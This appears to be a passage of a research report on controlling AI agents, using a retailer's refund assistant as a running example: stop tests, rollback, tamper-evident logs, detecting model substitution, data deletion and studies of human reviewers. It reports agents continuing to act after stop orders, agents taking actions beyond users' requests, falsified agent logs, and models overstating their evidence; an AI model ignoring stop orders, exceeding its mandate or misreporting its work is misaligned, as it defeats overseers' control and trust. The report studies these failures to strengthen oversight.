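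In a second experiment with six models, agents stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials and carried out 195 further actions in total. Gemini stopped every time, while the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped at most five times in 20. Munirathinam then added a program that ended the agent's run as soon as the order to stop appeared, and it worked in all 120 trials, with no later actions. The design almost guarantees this result, but the result confirms that the retailer should connect its stop button to the software that runs the agent, not to the conversation.

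The low rate of voluntary stopping may be partly a result of training models to ignore instructions hidden in documents. In the second experiment, the genuine stop order appeared in a tool's output, and *IH-BENCHMARK* rewards models for ignoring instructions found there. Such training can't explain why the two OpenAI models carried on after a stop order in the conversation itself.

Stopping an agent's run may not stop the actions it has already started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone interrupted a 30-second command. In all three trials, the software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect. Khan found a similar fault in all six frameworks. Each could report a cancellation even though at least one kind of tool call still took effect afterwards.

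The effect of a stop also depends on where in the system someone applies it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that if the provider stops the model from answering, the customer's program keeps running, along with any tool calls the model has already issued. For the retailer, a complete stop would have to block new tool calls, cancel those in progress where possible, and withdraw open approval requests. If those requests stayed open, an employee could approve a refund an hour after a colleague had stopped the assistant.

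Few researchers have published halt tests, and these ones used server checks and small test programs, not a shop's live assistant.

### Undoing what the system did

After a stop, the retailer has to deal with actions the assistant had already completed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An internal note on an order can meet all three, but a refund does not, because the retailer may have to ask the customer to return the money.

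Researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible and 31 as exactly reversible. The researchers made these draft ratings with AI assistance, and the figures describe which tools are available, not how often agents use them. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, again with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved towards irreversible, so the true share of irreversible tools may be higher than 57%.

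Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. A method that merged the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. If the assistant wrongly closes an order at noon and the customer changes her address at one, restoring the version from before the closure will lose the new address. A rollback drill should therefore include a later, legitimate change and check that it survives.

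Sometimes a fault leaves an agent without a complete record of what it has done. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery from such faults separately from ordinary competence, using 36 workflows and 36 faults in eight business areas. In one kind of fault, a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so the agent receives only a timeout. If the retailer's assistant retries a refund after such a timeout, it may refund the customer twice. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar failure in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, where a $15.50 checkout was duplicated. The agent's reply and the order of its actions had both passed the checks, and the duplicate was found only because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. The retailer can prevent a double refund by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

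### Handing over to a person

Published measurements of handover are scarce. Khan tested whether an action waits for a decision but did not measure the quality or speed of the decision. Waghmare and Sufi counted the moments when a person would have to decide but did not record what happened next. ISO/IEC's controllability specification contains no results.

The retailer would have to measure this itself. It could interrupt 50 test conversations and give each to an employee who had not seen it. It could then record how many minutes passed before the employee's first correct action, how often the employee had to ask the customer for information already given, and how often the employee missed a pending payment or a promise the assistant had made. Missing a pending payment or a promise is the most serious of these errors, because an employee who does not know about a pending refund may issue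 a second one.

### Strict limits and useful service

The FORGE results on customer service suggest that limits and usefulness can improve together, but systems in *CRM-Agent-Bench* did worse on tasks with prohibitions. They did the whole job in 66.8% of runs on those tasks, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions. This doesn't prove that prohibitions make agents less useful, since the tasks with prohibitions may have been harder in other ways.

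Palumbo and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they applied different controls to the same office, banking and travel tasks. The agent used GPT-4o, and the attacks were instructions hidden in the material that it read:

| Control, in addition to repeating the user's request | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Only tools that seem relevant to the request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
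| Check that the user asked for the action and that its target is legitimate | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No important action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests contain an attack. Restricting the tools would prevent about 11 successful attacks but block about 1,020 ordinary tasks, or 93 for each attack prevented. The strictest control would block about 370 for each attack prevented. A bank might accept that for large transfers, but a shop would not for questions about delivery.

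The two sets of results differ because the rules forbid different things. The customer-service rules mostly blocked actions that were wrong anyway, so blocking them steered the agent towards the right answer. A ban on acting after reading untrusted text also blocks many legitimate actions. For the retailer, whose assistant reads messages from strangers all day, it would block nearly every refund. Narrow rules about amounts, dates and identity block far fewer legitimate actions.

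Approval takes staff time. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval before every change. In 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, it would have produced 1,895 requests, or 1.57 per run. If the retailer had 1,000 such conversations a day and each approval took two minutes, employees would spend 52 hours a day on approvals. They might also start approving requests without reading them. An approval threshold of €200 avoids most of this work, provided that code checks the smaller refunds.

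### Overrides and equal treatment

An employee who overrides the assistant helps one customer but may treat others unfairly. Suppose 100 customers complain about faulty machines on day 32, two days after the returns window closes, and the assistant refuses them all. Twenty ask for a person, and employees give ten of them a refund. The assistant treated everyone alike, but getting a refund depended on asking for a person and on which employee answered.

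The retailer can't solve this by abolishing overrides, because it needs them to correct wrong refusals and EU law requires them for some systems. It can require employees to record whether each override corrects an error or grants an exception. If the assistant misread a delivery date, the retailer should look for other customers the same mistake affected and refund them too. If employees keep granting two days' grace, the retailer should either write that into the policy for everyone or tell employees to stop.

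None of the control tests described here compares the cases employees overrode with similar cases they left alone, but the retailer can do this from its own records. For each override, it would find the other cases with the same relevant facts and count how many had the same outcome. In the example, 90 customers with the same claim got nothing.

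## Trials of logs that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

The retailer can compare overridden cases with similar ones only if its records hold the relevant facts. Reconstructing a single disputed refund requires more detailed records. Suppose the retailer refunded €240 for the leaking espresso machine in March, and an internal auditor asks in November whether the refund followed the rules. By then the returns policy has changed, the provider has retired the AI model, and the employee who handled the case has left, so the auditor has to rely on the trace.

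### What the trace must hold

| Item | In this refund | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and when it arrived | What she asked for, and whether she was in time |
| User and permissions | Her account, the identity check, and what the assistant could do for her | Whether the money went to the owner of the order |
| Instruction and model versions | The version numbers of the standing instructions and model, and the settings | Whether a faulty update affected this case |
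| Documents as they then stood | The text of clause 4 on that day | Whether the limit was 30 days or 14 |
| Tool calls and results | The order lookup, any blocked attempt, the refund call and the payment system's answer | Whether the retailer paid once, twice or not at all |
| Approvals | Who approved which order and amount, and when | Whether anyone agreed before the money left |
| Output | The reply the customer received | What the retailer promised her |

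A log can record an action but omit details the auditor needs to reconstruct the decision. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not its arguments or the data it returned. If the retailer's log contains only "refund tool called", the auditor can't tell whether the refund was €24 or €240. Logging only a link to the returns policy causes a similar problem, because in November the link opens the new version. The retailer has to keep a copy of each version and log which one the model received.

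In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a similar list of fields, adding the agent's software version and, where one agent delegates to another, which agent made the request. To test whether separate fields help investigators, they planted failures in artificial logs. A text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned just that entry. Plain text search is a weak comparison, though, because commercial logging tools can already search by field.

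Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including rejected plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Since the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, the retailer loses less by omitting them than by omitting the policy text or the tool results.

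### Who recorded the approval

A log entry marked "approved" may not prove that anyone approved a payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment.

The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation for one e-mail, but the server's complete log held no permission, so this one e-mail disproves the firm's claim. The server's log covering the hour of another e-mail was lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues argue that the auditor should call this second e-mail undecidable, because the lost log may have contained a permission.

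Confirming the claim is much harder than disproving it, because the auditor has to match every e-mail sent in the period with a permission. The retailer's approval software should record each approval itself, with the order and the amount, instead of relying on the assistant to report that an employee agreed. Even this record can't show whether the employee understood the case.

### How a tamper-evident log works

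A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to it. The usual method relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each log entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it:

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
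|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, assistant requests a refund of €240 | START | 4a7f |
| 2 | 10:05, employee rejects the refund | 4a7f | c31e |
| 3 | 10:06, payment system pays €240 | c31e | 90b2 |

The fingerprints here are invented and shortened. If $H$ is the hash function, the chain is

$$f_1 = H(\text{entry 1}, \text{START}), \quad f_2 = H(\text{entry 2}, f_1), \quad f_3 = H(\text{entry 3}, f_2)$$

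Suppose someone later changes "rejects" to "approves" in entry 2 to hide the unauthorised payment. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets, say, 58d0. Entry 3 still stores c31e, so the chain is broken at that point.

The forger could also put 58d0 into entry 3, but this changes entry 3's fingerprint from 90b2. Anyone with full control of the log can recalculate every later entry and produce a new chain with no breaks. To make such a forgery detectable, the retailer has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The forged chain will then end in a different fingerprint from the one the outsider holds.

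Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by altering artificial logs of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In both cases it missed the change to the final entry, because no later entry stored its fingerprint. The 90% detection rate therefore reflects the choice of positions, since only the final entry was unprotected. Adding a joint fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries protected that entry too.

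The protection adds little overhead. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, and each entry occupied 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the batch fingerprints on a low-cost public blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral witness. The retailer doesn't need a blockchain because it can choose its auditor in advance.

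### False records that pass the check

A hash chain protects a log entry only after it has been written. If the software records an approval that never happened, the chain will preserve the false entry. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by altering the software that runs a coding agent. In 14 runs, the altered software left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

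Logs can also omit events without anyone falsifying them. SWE-agent, a widely used research program for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing replies for this or a similar reason, although each log looked complete.

Zhao and colleagues explain why closer reading can't solve this. Suppose the assistant makes two approved refunds and a third, unapproved one that it doesn't log. The log is the same as if the third refund had never happened, so no method that reads only that log can tell the two cases apart.

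Careful readers can miss changes to a log even when those changes leave detectable evidence. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals.

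The researchers had much more success with a second record kept outside the agent's software. It captured every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. A program then compared the two records, treating anything found only in the outside record as an omission from the agent's log and anything found only in the agent's log as suspect. Using rules fixed before the runs began, the program found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it found real gaps in 15 of them.

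An earlier test shows that the rules need tuning for each log format. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals until the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may be different for customer service. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the agent's own software wrote the log.

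The retailer's bank already keeps a second record of its payments, so each month the retailer can look for refunds that appear in only one of the two records. But a wrongly refused refund won't appear in the bank's record, so the retailer also needs a copy of each conversation from the chat service or another system that the assistant can't edit.

### What the audit-trail systems have measured

Some of the best-known work on audit trails proposes designs without measuring how well they work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) describes a log that covers a model's whole life, from training data to incidents in use. The log records human decisions alongside technical events. For example, after an entry for a new model version, the next entry would name the manager who approved its release and give the reason and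 any conditions.

The researchers illustrate the design with an imagined bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could look up which version and instructions the assistant was using that day and who had authorised them. The researchers also published a small working program, which shows that developers can build such a log. They claim that adding one takes modest effort, but they report no measurements of speed, storage or usefulness to investigators.

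Nian and colleagues report measurements from three separate studies that used their own tools. Their scan of six open-source agent projects, published in April 2026, found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Such flaws could let an attacker corrupt a record, but the scan did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a decision. SWE-agent was one of the six projects, and only a comparison with an outside record revealed its missing replies.

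Their second study measured a program that checks each tool call before it takes effect and writes the result to a signed, hash-chained log. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which a customer waiting several seconds for a reply would not notice. This is good evidence that speed is no obstacle to detailed logging. The program stopped all 48 hand-picked attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

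The third study tested a way to identify which agent wrote which part of a text when logs are missing. While several agents wrote a text together, the software slightly adjusted their choice of words to leave a hidden statistical signal. An auditor with the key could later attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 22% and 24%. The method works only if developers add the signal in advance, and it can't show whether an employee approved a refund. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited any one system.

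A long log is hard to use even when it is complete. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, used a model to organise a coding agent's log into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one example, the agent added a function to a software library and ended by reporting one successful test run. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the main function, and that the agent had added a check for missing data only afterwards. A reviewer could therefore see which test supported which part of the work.

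Ordinary code copies the underlying records, but the model infers how they are linked, and Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be wrong. *Hearsay* gives another reason for caution, because the models there overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. Kim and colleagues present two examples and no trial with reviewers, so nobody knows whether the graph helps people find errors.

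*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tested a different approach on 145 questions about company reports. The system stores facts in a network of companies, reports and pages, so each passage it retrieves comes with a record of its source and why the system chose it. With strict scoring and a small model, it answered 11.0% of questions correctly, against 11.7% for ordinary keyword search, so the extra structure did not improve accuracy.

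The citations were somewhat better. Lunyakin scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that falls when an answer cites wrong passages or omits right ones. The new system scored 0.515 and keyword search 0.463. Keyword search also took 16.8% of its passages from the wrong company. For a question about Amazon's profit, its top result came from Nike's report. The new system took no passages from the wrong company, because a rule excluded other companies, but about a fifth of its passages came from the wrong year.

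Lunyakin did not test a keyword search filtered by company name, which might have done as well. The retrieval step chose the same passages in the same order when repeated, for all 145 questions. This repeatability would help an auditor, but Lunyakin did not test whether the record saves auditors time or helps them catch mistakes.

### Why a full log may not allow a replay

Even with a complete log, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the March refund decision by running it again. The provider may have retired the model, and a hosted model can give different answers to identical input.

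Parts of the system other than the model can also vary between runs. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. They reran the code the agents had written, without calling a model again. They reproduced 42 runs using the recorded settings, and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the difference was in printed output, and the gap shrank from 26 runs to four when they compared only database changes and test results. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand which results have to match, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

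The auditor can test the decision in other ways:

- **Check the rule.** If the machine arrived on 2 March and the customer complained on 22 March, 20 days had passed, which was within the 30-day limit. This needs no model.
- **Play back the recorded answers.** The auditor runs the application again but gives it the model's logged replies instead of new ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, offers this mode and does not promise exact replay of hosted models. The method shows whether the approval check would have stopped the payment, but not whether the model would have requested it again.
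- **Repeat the case.** If the model version is still available, the auditor can submit the logged input 100 times. Ninety-six refusals would suggest a systematic error, and three would suggest a rare one. The retailer can run such tests on typical cases before it adopts a model and keep the results for when the model is gone.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation can trace a decision even if the model wouldn't give the same answer again. The organisation has to keep the input, the exchanges with other systems, the checks it made and the result it accepted. These records are enough to establish what happened to a refund, for example, but not why the model produced one answer rather than another.

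### Checking which model the provider ran

The model name in the log usually comes from the provider. A dishonest provider or reseller could charge for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. Customers can look for signs of this in the replies.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a batch of replies contains too many that would be unusual for the advertised model. The researchers tried it on services offering two openly available models. When one reply in ten came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the service used only the advertised model, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. At that rate, a retailer that tested monthly could expect almost one false alarm a year.

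*KBF* (2026) tests what a reseller's model knows and compares the results with those from the model developer's own service. It detected all 155 model substitutions that would have saved the reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But the method assumes that the developer's own service is honest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also warns that a dishonest reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Using ordinary customer messages as test questions would reduce this risk.

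These methods judge many replies together, so they can't show which model handled the refund in March. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show this, because it proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model's parameters. However, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that figure assumes a separate proof for each token.

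According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), zero-knowledge proofs cover a version of the model that uses integer or fixed-point arithmetic, while the real service uses floating-point. The two versions can choose different tokens, in which case even an honest provider can't prove its answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none sold zero-knowledge proofs as a product.

Some chips can certify which software they are running, but customers then have to trust the chip maker. Customers can also rerun a request and compare the calculations, but only if they have the model's parameters, which providers of closed models don't release. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside record exactly. The match confirms what the two sides sent each other, but not which model generated the replies. For a closed model,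 the retailer can log the version name and request number that the provider returns, and make the provider contractually responsible for their accuracy.

### Keeping records and deleting personal data

An auditor wants a log that nobody can change, but a customer may have a right to have her data deleted. Suppose her complaint mentioned that she was recovering from surgery. The refund didn't depend on this, but a log that copies every message will keep it. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose.

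*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for keeping too much information in its logs of deletion requests. The paper advises companies to log only what is essential, keep deleted data out of the logs and set an expiry date for old logs.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that the obvious technical ways to hide details in a log each weaken it. If software removes details before writing an entry, an auditor can't tell what is missing. If it stores only fingerprints of the data, no program can check a rule against the original. Encryption leaves the text readable to whoever holds the key, which is often the company under audit.

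A more practical design keeps the sensitive text outside the hash chain. The retailer encrypts the customer's message, stores it separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain. It deletes the message by destroying the key, which also makes any backup copies unreadable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a similar method, clearing the encrypted text after a set period but keeping each entry's fingerprint and decision. The chain still passes verification, so an auditor could confirm that an employee approved €240 but could no longer read the complaint.

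In *Agent Flight Recorder*, software calculates the key for each entry from a key for its batch, so a deleted entry key can be recalculated while the batch key exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this, but their formula also lets anyone with the master key recreate the batch key. A separate random key for each case would avoid the problem. The paper leaves open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

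A fingerprint can reveal personal data, because someone with a list of e-mail addresses can calculate the fingerprint of each and look for a match in the log. The retailer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the text before calculating its fingerprint, and destroying that number along with the key.

The application also has to delete whatever it derived from the message. If the assistant summarizes past conversations, one of the summaries may mention the surgery. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) recommends deleting every summary whose source text included the deleted message. Under this rule, if customers delete a share $p$ of messages and each summary draws on $f$ messages, the probability that a summary is kept is about $(1-p)^f$. With 10% of messages deleted, 66% of summaries based on four messages are kept, but almost none of those based on 200. Short summaries of a few messages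 are therefore easier to keep.

Deleting everything early can harm customers too. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) argues that records of data sharing let an auditor check whether a company shared more than it should have. The right to deletion also has exceptions, such as for records that the law requires or that a company needs for legal claims. The retailer could delete the full conversation once the period for complaints has passed, but keep the order number, dates, amount, policy version and approval for longer. Where the AI Act's six-month minimum applies, both periods would normally have to be at least that long.

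Fewer people need to read the logs than the retailer might assume. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets an auditor investigating three entries receive the keys for only those three. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging each time someone inspects the records, and warn that companies could use audit data to monitor their workers. The retailer's approval log, for example, shows how many minutes each employee spent on every refund.

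## Experiments with people who check AI output

The retailer's approval log can show that an employee spent 40 seconds on a refund before accepting it, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake. Rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that reviewers will notice mistakes, as are many requirements for explanations and citations. Researchers test this assumption by giving people AI answers, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they accept.

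### Trust and accuracy

Appropriate reliance on an AI system means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older research on two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The retailer's employee makes an error of commission if she approves a wrong refund on the assistant's advice, and an error of omission if she overlooks a double payment because the assistant didn't mention it.

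An explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. Suppose the assistant recommends a refund or a refusal in 100 cases, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and an employee makes the final decision:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All recommendations accepted | 68 | 80 |
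| Correct final decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 66 + 6 = 72 |

With explanations, the employee accepts six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so her accuracy stays the same. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would think the explanations had worked. The assistant alone would also have made 80 correct decisions. A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

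### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations on 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither:

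| What Theta showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants often accepted wrong answers, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

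Sources alone gave the best overall accuracy, but that result depends on how often Theta is right. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, explanations alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone once Theta was right more than about 75% of the time. People shown only explanations would still accept more wrong answers than people shown only sources.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, so participants could often discover Theta's mistake by opening one, but 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to open sources.

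Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil more than two-thirds of South America's population, but listed 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, other differences between the questions could explain some of this difference. Still, a retailer that has a second model polish the assistant's explanations may remove contradictions that would have warned an employee.

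In a field experiment, written reasons also made evaluators more likely to follow an AI's recommendations (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). The 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations with no AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and reasons, and made 3,002 decisions.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. An employee can check "delivered on 2 March, complaint on 22 March, limit 30 days" in seconds, but she can't check "limescale has worn out a seal" without seeing the machine, so the second explanation may persuade her without helping her check the answer.

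### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

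Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The others could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. About 70% of both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, some of the difference may come from losing good help rather than from being misled.

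Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the two sides of reliance separately. They had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each about skin conditions. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system, judged whether its cited passages supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but did not exceed CORA's. The researchers then looked only at cases where CORA could have corrected or misled the physician:

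| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the citations seemed supportive, physicians made better decisions if CORA was right and worse ones if it was wrong. The table's second row is based on only 48 decisions. The study had no group without citations, and physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those already convinced by the answer may have read the passages more generously, so the table can't prove that the citations caused physicians to change their minds.

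The results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who assigned sources at random and found that the sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Those sources often contained the correct fact, whereas a passage about the right disease that doesn't settle the diagnosis contains nothing that contradicts the error. For the retailer, a link to the exact clause is therefore safer than a link to a general page about returns.

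The direction of an error can also affect whether people correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 that was attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. The exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

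When the mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the low one, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, in a regression. When the mark was too high, whether it was attributed to a colleague or an AI made no detectable difference. Teachers also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected, so most of the remaining error had little to do with AI. But if employees reviewing refunds behave the same way, they may be less likely to correct the assistant's wrongful refusals than a colleague's.

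Some professionals are too reluctant to accept AI output. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers who studied highly experienced auditors report that those without newly required digital skills reacted defensively to AI-supported advice. A test that counts only the AI errors a reviewer accepts would give a high score to someone who rejected all the output, including the correct parts.

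Incentives also affect whether people look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. If the retailer bases its credit staff's pay on repayment rates, they may not open the explanations that would reveal discrimination.

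### Approving an agent's actions

In an approval step, the reviewer judges an action before it happens, often with little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless alone but break a rule because of earlier steps. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The retailer has a similar problem if the assistant splits a €240 refund into two payments of €120 and an employee sees only the second.

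The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
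| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The estimated benefit after adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, and reviewers let through 7 of 30 of these with each of the two fuller screens.

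Employees need enough time to read the better screens. If a manager expects 200 approvals an hour from each employee, that leaves 18 seconds per request, less than half the median time that volunteers spent with the full log.

Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to more careful decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a model reviewed actions for another, and a third set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action.

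The third group saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some may have liked the extra action, so an approval wasn't necessarily an oversight. Even in the group asked to approve each action, the figures imply that about 40% of excessive actions went ahead.

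Habitual approval is clearest in a study of a coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

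An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers rejected only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default, and the testers had none of their own projects at risk. The results still suggest that an employee who approves routine commands all day adds little protection.

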